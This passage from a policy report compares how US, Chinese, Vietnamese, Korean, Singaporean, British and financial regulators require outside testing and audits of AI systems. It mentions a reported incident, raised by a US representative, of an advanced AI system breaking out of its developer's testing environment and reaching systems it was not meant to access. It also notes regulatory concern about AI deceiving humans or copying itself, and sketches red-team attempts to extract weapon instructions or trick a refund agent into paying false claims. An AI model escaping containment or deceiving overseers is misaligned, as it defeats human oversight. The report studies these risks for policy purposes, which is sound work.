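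The law firms disagree about New York's definitions. Latham & Watkins describes the thresholds in all three states as materially identical. Levi and colleagues write that New York adds a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at 100 people. Their figures match the version of the bill that New York's legislature first passed, so they may predate later amendments.

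*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, offers a political explanation for why these laws are modest. It compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed to gain support, while those that matched existing industry practice had become law. Leading developers already published frameworks and hired some outside evaluators, so they could accept a duty to describe both.

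Illinois went further than that practice, and other states may follow. Virginia has told officials to study the feasibility of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are outside bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI, according to DLA Piper. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, although the firm calls the Illinois Act the only American AI law that requires third-party audits.

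### From compliance to adequacy

A company that writes its own rules can pass a compliance audit even if those rules are weak. The developer in the example above followed its framework and still released a model with a poorly tested filter. Two federal proposals would have an outsider judge whether the framework itself is good enough.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a licensed IVO to check compliance and assess whether the framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license the IVOs. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the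 same office, says the draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, up from its current $15 million.

In return, the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

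On 23 July, the same two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill based on the draft's AI safety provisions, as announced in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates the two kinds of examination and applies them to different companies:

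| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who carries it out | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
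| What it asks | Did the developer follow its framework? | Do the framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |

The lower tier would cover a young company that spends heavily but earns little, which Illinois would not cover. The upper tier would probably cover only a handful of companies. The bill would let officials raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. That seems a mistake if developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation.

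The bill comes much closer to requiring testing than the Illinois Act does. Auditors and IVOs would have access to "systems" and personnel as well as documents. Applicants for an IVO licence would have to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they intend to use. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. If a finding came from an attack on a model's safeguards, reproducing it would seem to require running the model.

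Even so, the bill defines an assessment as a "review" and doesn't expressly require the IVO to run any tests. The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days of the bill becoming law. If those requirements included tests, the bill would reach step 4, outside testing. Otherwise, an IVO could comply by critiquing the developer's test records, though with more authority than an Illinois auditor.

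The bill treats mitigation as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. A test can measure how often a filter fails, but the bill also leaves the IVO to decide something like how many deaths to weigh against a cure for a disease, which testing can't determine.

An IVO could not veto a release. The developer would have 14 days to respond to the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. If the IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable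 only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic risk. If Congress had passed it quickly, the Illinois audits might never have begun. Even so, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier AI, welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

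LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By December, Trahan had revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the new version doesn't override stronger state laws, which removes the threat to Illinois's law.

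### Testing before release

Other bills would have the government examine models before release. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers above a computing threshold to first submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would fully qualify as step 4, because the government would run the model itself.

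Two more proposals appeared in early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime that bars the sale of advanced models without approval. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of a SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, both proposals and the revised FRONTIER Act would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime, and would let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three. None has become law.

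Some developers have asked for rules like these. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* calls for "independent oversight" of powerful AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 for compulsory third-party testing that could block a release.

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security in June 2026 without waiting for Congress to act. Latham & Watkins describe the order as setting up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the government may have access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

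The government's actions soon cast doubt on whether the framework was voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, and Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Outsiders can't judge how good the testing is. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

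A White House body called the SI Force has also set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. If developers meet it, outside audits will start a year before Illinois requires them. But the deadline may not be legally binding, since Congress has not passed a law requiring such audits. A developer could also hire an "external safety auditor" for anything from a document review to a month of attacks on its model.

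| Measure | Role of the outside party | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits compliance every year | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 53 | None required | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | Judges compliance and adequacy | Discussion draft; its safety part led to the FRONTIER Act |
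| FRONTIER Act | Audits compliance; for the largest developers, also judges adequacy | Introduced in the House; sponsor has revised it |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Government tests models before release | Proposed in the Senate; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Government approves models before release | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluates models and can block them | Discussion draft |
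| Executive order of June 2026 | Government reviews models before release, formally by consent | In operation |

### Should the law require a test before release?

The best argument for compulsory testing before release is that an audit can come too late. An Illinois auditor who starts work in December 2028 could be reading about a model that the developer released in February and replaced in August. The auditor's recommendations might improve the next framework, but they can't undo harm that model caused. If the developer published the model's weights, nobody can withdraw it.

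A second argument is that the country shouldn't accept high-stakes AI outputs based solely on trust in institutions when it could ask for verifiable evidence. The Federation of American Scientists makes this argument in its 2026 paper on strengthening the June order, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. A compliance audit supplies some evidence, but most of it comes from the developer.

The most serious objection is that testers don't yet know how to do the work these laws would require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's blueprint. It argues that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. It describes the blueprint as a sequence with unstated prerequisites, so its objection is largely to the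 order of the steps. If a government requires audits before anyone has developed the methods, auditors will check something easier instead.

In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers can change their methods as models change, whereas Congress might take years to amend a statute. Licensing verifiers deals better with outdated methods than with missing ones. Before granting a licence, the Commerce Department must find that every element of an applicant's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. If no adequate method exists, an honest official would have to refuse every applicant, and the assessments would never start.

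The objection is weaker against tests that look for failures, because one successful attack is enough to disprove a claim of safety. A tester who extracts weapon instructions from a model has found an important failure, even without a method for estimating overall catastrophic risk. Current testing methods therefore give more support to a rule that lets the government stop a model after a demonstrated failure than to one that requires proof of safety before every release. Under an approval regime like the one in the MONITOR Act, the government would have to decide what to do with a model that passed every available test, knowing that the tests were incomplete.

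Opponents also point to cost and delay. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. A long test would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones. But the federal bills apply to a small number of very large companies that already face a government review of up to 30 days, so a compulsory test of similar length would add little delay. A statute could also add published criteria and a right of appeal, which the current arrangement appears to lack. Anthropic's experience in June suggests that a developer might prefer a formal licensing law to an informal arrangement.

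Release may not be the right time for the test, because a test just before release comes too late if the model does damage during development. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was not meant to access. The following month, Subramanyam sought new language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Illinois requires large developers to send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. The FRONTIER Act would go further and bring internal use within the IVO's assessment and the Secretary's emergency powers, so an outsider could examine a model that the developer never intended to sell.

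## How do China, Vietnam, South Korea, Singapore and Britain have AI systems tested?

Chinese officials test public chatbots before release, and a company whose model fails has to change it and try again. Vietnam's new AI law requires outside certification for some high-risk systems. South Korea encourages certification but doesn't require it, while Singapore and Britain mostly try to help a testing industry grow. The five countries compare as follows on the four-step scale.

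| Country | General duty on companies | Step the rules guarantee | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Assess public generative AI services and file them with the authorities | 2 on paper, 4 in practice | August 2023 |
| Vietnam | Assess high-risk systems; obtain a certificate for some of them | At least 3 where a certificate is compulsory | March 2026 |
| South Korea | Manage and document risks; try to obtain certification | 1 | January 2026 |
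| Singapore | None; toolkit and outside testing are voluntary | None | – |
| Britain | None; outside testing is voluntary | None | – |

### China's question banks

Article 17 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice the requirement applies to every AI service open to the public, including chatbots and image generators. The measures do not cover internal research and use (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026).

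*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, sets out the details. It is formally only recommended, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for filing a large model. It lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", including terrorism, pornography and incitement to subvert state power. Nine are forms of discrimination, and the rest include copyright infringement, defamation and breaches of privacy. The assessor builds three banks of test questions, updates them at least monthly, and draws random samples from them.

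| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for checks by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

Press accounts have confused these figures. For example, 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) applied the 95% refusal rate to the bank of 2,000 questions, but that rate applies to the separate bank of 500.

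The third question bank includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a company can't pass by having its chatbot refuse everything sensitive. This is sensible test design, whatever one thinks of the content rules. Testers of safety filters elsewhere face the same problem, because a filter that blocks every request would pass a test that only checks whether bad requests are blocked.

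The 90% pass mark is an average over all the risks, so a model can pass while failing some of them entirely. The first bank needs only 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk. A model that answered every question on three of those risks badly could still expect to score 92.5% if it handled everything else perfectly. The minimum quotas for the 31 risks add up to only 1,130 questions, and whoever builds the bank can choose what the other 870 cover.

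The standard applies the 90% mark to the model's raw output, before any filter has processed it, so it measures the model rather than the controls around it. But the Guangzhou municipal government's filing guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, tells applicants to supply two kinds of test account, one with the moderation layer on and one with it off. An official could test the filter directly by putting the same question to both accounts and comparing the answers. Few of the Western rules described earlier provide for anything so specific.

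The test still mostly covers the content a system generates. If the retailer's refund agent served the public in China, the three question banks would not check whether it could pay out $900. The standard's predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), told providers to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help to create biological weapons. Neither version lists these dangers among the 31 risks, so a chatbot can pass without anyone checking for them.

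### Who runs the Chinese tests

The provider does the first assessment, and under the 2024 document it could do this itself or hire a third-party agency. Three responsible people had to sign an in-house report. The provider could report that it had failed a requirement if it explained why and, where its measures had fallen short, gave a plan for meeting the requirement. As written, China's rules therefore reach step 2, the company's own testing.

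According to the Guangzhou guide, the provincial internet office then reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the model fails, the company adjusts it and resubmits. If it passes, the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), reviews the documents again and does a technical review before issuing a filing number. Without a number, a company may be unable to launch its service, and some app stores refuse to list it.

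This takes China to step 4 in practice, although Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the rounds of consultation and testing with local offices. Two leading scholars disagreed on whether the system amounted to registration or licensing, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. Bit Wise concluded that regulators get access before launch and can block a service. Pi and colleagues also class the system as approval before market entry.

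What happens in the official tests is much less clear than what the standard prescribes. The lawyers expected the tests to focus mainly on content, and some told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced testing to agencies they didn't name. Others disagreed about whether provincial offices tested models or just forwarded the paperwork. Marketing-Interactive's *Chinese censors reportedly test AI models to embody 'socialist values'*, which relays a Financial Times report, describes local officials questioning the models, mostly about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

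The workload gives some reason to doubt how deep the tests go. By August 2024, 190 models had been successfully filed, and one lawyer said the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was already struggling to keep up. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the total at 1,245 on 31 October 2026, including 133 added in the previous two months, or more than two a day. Provincial offices share the work, but Pi and colleagues also doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions.

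Another 955 applications had gone through registration, a lighter process for products that call a model somebody else has already filed. The refund agent would probably belong here. The Guangzhou guide doesn't require a safety assessment report for registration. But the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau has warned these applicants against relying on the underlying model's filing, according to Yicai's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026). The bureau wrote that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety, and that companies must assess their own applications. It added that a written policy may count against a company that can't show it ever carried the policy out.

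After launch, the provider does most of the testing and must reassess its service in-house after important updates. Under rules from 2026, providers of companion chatbots must also send the provincial authorities a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins.

### Vietnam: certificates for some systems

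The *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) of Vietnam's National Assembly took effect on 1 March 2026. It requires a conformity assessment of every high-risk system before use and again after significant changes, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. Systems that the Prime Minister designates need certification before use. For other high-risk systems, the provider may be able to do the assessment itself, according to The Shiv's *Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*.

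In June 2026 Vietnam's government listed 46 high-risk AI systems in a decision that took effect on 15 August. They fall into six sectors: education, ethnic and religious affairs, healthcare, banking, transport and justice, according to *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026), a notice from VGP, the government's news service. High-risk systems must be assessed, but that status doesn't by itself require an outside certificate, so the number that need one may be well below 46.

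Systems already in use have more time to comply. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the deadline is September 2027 for those in education, healthcare and banking, and 1 March 2027 for the rest. A hospital that bought a listed diagnostic tool in 2025 can therefore keep using it for now, but it needs the assessment before installing a new one.

Compulsory certification reaches at least step 3, and step 4 only if the certifier must run the system. The Shiv's early commentary noted that Vietnam's law left the certification method, technical standards and approved assessors to be decided later. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) describes a decree of 30 April 2026 as the first detailed guidance on carrying out the law.

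### South Korea: an effort, not a result

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Its main category is "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in healthcare, hiring and loan decisions. Companies that provide such systems must have a risk management plan, arrange human oversight and keep documents showing what they did. Article 30 also requires them to "endeavour" to obtain verification or certification beforehand. A company that considers certification and decides against it has arguably met this requirement, so the Act guarantees only step 1.

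The Act instead requires public bodies that want to use high-impact AI to give priority consideration to products that have passed verification or certification. A supplier that hopes to sell software to public hospitals therefore has a reason to pay for an outside assessment, even though no one can fine it for going without.

Developers of the largest models must also identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the same as in Illinois, but Korea doesn't require an outside auditor. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

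### Singapore: pairing companies with testers

Singapore has no general law that requires companies to test AI. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority introduced AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework and software toolkit, in 2022 and released the code publicly in 2023. Companies use it on their own systems, completing a checklist of processes under 11 governance principles and running technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. The toolkit was built for conventional models that classify or predict, so the authority later added a second one, Project Moonshot, for language models. Neither toolkit sets a legal pass mark, and companies that use them are doing step 2 work voluntarily.

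In the Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, the authority and its AI Verify Foundation matched 17 organisations that were deploying generative AI with 16 outside firms that specialise in testing. The firms tested working applications, in fields such as healthcare and finance, rather than the underlying models. This matters because the same model can be safe in one product and unsafe in another. For example, a general benchmark can show that a model rarely produces abusive text, but not whether a particular refund agent checks who it is paying.

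Much of the difficulty came before testing began, when deployers and testers had to decide which failures mattered for the application and often had to create test data because suitable data seldom existed. Checking only final answers was inadequate for applications with several steps, as it would be for the refund agent. Testers relied heavily on language models to grade the results. The pilot's report recommended doing this with skill and caution, which in practice means having people check the models' grading.

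Singapore followed the pilot with a draft starter kit for testing applications built on language models, covering risks such as invented facts, data leaks and hostile prompts. In July 2025 it turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Singapore's AI safety institute also worked with South Korea's on the test of office and customer-service agents described earlier.

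### Britain: a plan for a profession

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025. The department identified four obstacles to a good market for third-party assessment: uneven quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information about the systems being assessed, and too little innovation in testing methods. It chose professional certification of individual assessors as the most promising way to raise quality, and judged that the standards needed to accredit firms were not yet mature.

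The department promised to bring together a group of industry and professional bodies to draft a code of ethics, then a skills framework and guidance on what information assessors need. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications planned for spring 2026. These steps may produce better assessors, but none gives an assessor the right to examine a company's system or requires the company to hire one.

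Britain's AI Security Institute runs tests, often on leading models before release, and its work would count as step 4 if the law required it. But developers take part by agreement. They can legally decline or offer less access than the institute wants, and the institute can't stop a release because of what it finds. Refusing may embarrass an influential developer but would hardly affect a little-known one. The financial regulator's live testing of AI is also voluntary, and firms apply to take part.

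Since February 2024, British central government departments have had to publish records of algorithmic tools that affect the public or interact with people directly. Pi and colleagues counted roughly 80 records by 2025. Each department describes its own tools, no regulator reviews the entries, and failure to register a tool doesn't prevent its use. The register includes a police tool for grading the risk of future domestic abuse, but the scheme doesn't require anyone outside the police to test it.

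### Write the test first, or train the testers first?

China can test more than a thousand services because the same content rules apply to every chatbot. The questions can be reused, the scoring is partly automatic, and officials can compare the score with a pass mark. Refund limits and hospital summaries, by contrast, differ from one organisation to another. In the Singapore pilot, testers had to work out the important failures in such applications case by case, which suggests that a fixed question bank would have missed many of them.

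Companies can also be coached to pass a published test. Companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions, far more than the later standard's minimum, according to a 2024 Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. 9to5Mac, citing the same newspaper, describes specialised agencies that help companies pass. Local governments have added to the incentive to pass. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, Pi and colleagues report.

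This partly supports Soder and Oueslati's argument about Europe, that assessors will appear once the law creates demand for them. Demand quickly created an industry in China. But an agency that a company pays to get its model through a test has little reason to look for failures the test doesn't cover. A government that makes testing compulsory would need to specify both the pass mark and who the tester works for.

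Building the market first avoids locking in a poor test, and Singapore's approach has probably taught its testers more about real applications than a statutory checklist would have. Its weakness is that participation is voluntary. The 17 deployers in the pilot were willing to let outsiders look for faults, but a company that suspects its product is unsafe can stay away. South Korea's purchasing preference is a modest remedy because it puts companies that stay away at a disadvantage, but only when they want to sell to the state.

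Vietnam will require any existing AI system that needs a certificate to get one during 2027, so the country must find competent certifiers within months. Britain is still deciding what assessors should know.

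## Do financial and medical regulators require independent testing of AI?

American bank supervisors have expected independent checks of statistical models since at least 2011, but the person checking may work for the same bank. In medicine, a regulator or notified body examines test results before an AI diagnostic device goes on sale, but the manufacturer normally produces those results. An EU law on digital security in finance has the strongest requirement for outside testing, making large banks hire outsiders to attack their live systems. It covers AI only where a bank's important systems use it.

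### How a bank checks its own models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, spot suspicious payments and estimate future losses. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risk that such models are wrong or that staff misuse them. The central idea of the guidance, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective people with enough expertise to find a model's limitations and enough influence to get it changed.

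Under SR 11-7, the people who validated a model were generally supposed to have no part in building or using it and no stake in whether it passed. Developers may lose a bonus if their model fails, and even careful ones tend to overlook their own mistaken assumptions. But the guidance didn't require an outside firm, and most large banks set up their own validation teams. Developers could even do some of the validation themselves, as long as someone independent reviewed it critically.

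Suppose a bank builds a model that predicts which small businesses will default on their loans. The validators look at three things.

They first check whether the model is conceptually sound by examining its design, assumptions and data. They might find, for example, that the developers used only loans from 2012 to 2019, when few businesses failed.

They then compare predictions with outcomes. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, about 30 should default. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely push the number much above 40, so 55 defaults would suggest that the model is too optimistic. The validators would still have to rule out a recession, which makes many borrowers default together. They also can't make this comparison for businesses the bank turned away, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

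Finally, they check whether the model keeps working. The bank might start lending to restaurants, which barely appeared in the original data.

Two of these checks measure how the model performs, so validation is much closer to technical testing than to a compliance audit. On the four-step scale it is step 2, the company's own testing, but with a safeguard that most of the AI laws described above don't include. For example, the EU's AI Act requires the recruitment firm to test its tool but lets the people who built it do all the testing.

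### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew SR 11-7 and issued new guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the same three parts of validation. It calls for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and says the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on the bank's organisational structure. That claim is accurate but incomplete, and a bank that wants to merge its validators with its developers could cite it.

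The agencies also made the guidance less demanding in other ways. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the new text lets the frequency vary. A bank should generally validate a model before using it, but a bank with an urgent business need may use the model before validation if it takes precautions, such as limiting how staff use it.

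The biggest change is probably how examiners treat a bank that ignores the guidance. SR 11-7 was never law, but banks treated it much like a requirement. The new guidance states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice, so a bank with no validation would be taking a serious risk. The risk is lower for a bank with weak validation and no losses so far.

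### Generative AI falls outside it

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes software that only follows fixed rules. If a bank used the refund agent from the earlier example, the guidance would cover a conventional statistical model that scores each claim for fraud, but not the language model that talks to customers or the hard $200 limit in the payment software. The bank's general risk management is supposed to deal with anything the guidance doesn't cover.

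The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the guidance, promised a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future". Quartz (2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged in May that banks were relying on existing risk frameworks for AI. For generative AI, those frameworks now exclude the supervisors' guidance on model risk.

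The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI, a usage that comes from a recent executive order. In the framework, the OCC (2026) recommends judging a system by the harm it could do and the freedom it has, not by how sophisticated it is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. These criteria are a better way to choose what to test than the April guidance's definition of a model, which excludes the simple agent.

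Under the OCC's framework, higher-consequence uses "may warrant" more independent validation. The rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But none of this binds banks. The OCC doesn't even expect them to assess themselves against the framework, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes. The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, has published a similar aid with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

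In practice, a large bank may still find it hard to deploy an untested agent. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests generative AI and who challenges it, because they must still keep banks safe and sound. That seems likely, but how hard examiners can press is less certain because recent policies raise the bar for criticising banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap those policies.

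### What a validator on the payroll can and can't do

In-house validators have access to the code and the data, know how loan officers actually use a model, and are still there when the bank changes it six months later. If they have the authority SR 11-7 described, they can also stop a model before the bank uses it with customers.

The internal auditors at WorldCom, a telephone company that collapsed in 2002, uncovered its accounting fraud after the finance chief had asked them to delay their work. The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed it. The American Banker article uses WorldCom's internal audit department as an example of checks that exist on paper without challenging anyone, but the department did the opposite. Its auditors could take their findings over the finance chief's head to the board's audit committee, an option that a validator who reports to the head of lending does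 not have.

JPMorgan's "London Whale" trades lost about $6 billion in 2012, even though the bank had separate model validators, as SR 11-7 expected. The trading unit wanted a new model for measuring its risk, and the validators approved it in January of that year. The new model cut the unit's measured risk by about half. The bank later found that a spreadsheet formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made markets look less volatile than they were. Its internal inquiry also found some evidence that the validators had rushed under pressure from the unit. They were separate from the unit but had too little time and influence.

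Even good validators share some of their employer's interests. If a model estimates lower risk, the bank may be able to hold less capital, and both the developers and the validators work for the bank. Validators also don't publish their reports, so the public depends on supervisors to read them, which makes it worrying if supervisors step back. *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reported that risk managers think American regulators are substituting internal auditors for supervisors, and fear for the auditors' independence.

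Models bought from a vendor are harder to validate because the bank may never see the code or the training data. The 2026 guidance still calls for validation, by either the bank or an outsider, and suggests comparing the model's outputs with what later happened. That works for a credit score, but much less well for a language model whose supplier may update it before many outcomes are known.

### Singapore, the Financial Stability Board and Britain

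By contrast, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover every financial institution and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Firms remain accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide (CNA, 2026, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*), so a bank must still answer complaints about a chatbot that comes from a supplier.

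Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the other main expectations as clear accountability, management of risk throughout a system's life, and effort in proportion to the risk. These concern a firm's internal management and don't include outside testing. Oversight duties start in October 2027. Life-cycle controls, which included testing in the 2025 draft, follow in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS will consult again on AI agents in 2027. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, but they have more force than the current American guidance because how well a firm follows them can affect the regulator's view of how risky the firm is.

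The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the largest economies, can recommend measures but can't require them. Its October 2025 report on AI dealt mainly with how authorities can monitor adoption and the industry's dependence on a few suppliers. In a comment to the board on a report about AI risks, Certavixx Technologies, a technology vendor, objected that a supervisor can't readily test whether a control operated when a decision was made. It wants time-stamped records for every material AI system. Certavixx has an obvious interest in that remedy, but its complaint is fair.

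Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs a voluntary scheme, AI Live Testing, that helps firms test AI shortly before or during real use. The first group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, with Advai, a British testing company, as technical partner. Testing with real customers can expose problems that a laboratory test would miss. Taking part doesn't mean the regulator has approved a firm's system.

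### When the law orders an attack

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, comes much closer to requiring outside testing. It requires certain financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers use real attackers' methods to try to break into live systems.

National authorities or the European Central Bank choose the firms, based on their importance and their exposure to technology risk. They typically choose systemically important banks, clearing houses and securities depositories. The smallest firms are exempt. A chosen firm must undergo a test at least every three years, unless its authority sets a different interval.

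An outside intelligence provider first works out who might attack the firm and how. A "red team" then attacks for at least 12 weeks. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real attack. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the firm has to plan repairs. Finally, the authority attests that the test followed the rules. A bank can receive this attestation even if the red team got into every system.

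Banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must always use external red teams, so for these largest banks the law clearly reaches step 4, outside testing. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves and there is no conflict of interest, but every third test must be external. At the normal interval of three years, such a firm could go nine years between external tests.

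If the bank's refund agent supported an important function, a red team could try to manipulate it into paying a false claim or use its access to reach other systems. The law also allows tests to include the bank's technology suppliers, and several banks can share one test of the same supplier. But it doesn't require testers to target AI, and they may find it easier to get in with a stolen password. The law also doesn't address accuracy or fairness, so years of these tests would not reveal that a credit model overestimates risk in one district.

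### One eye test, two reviews

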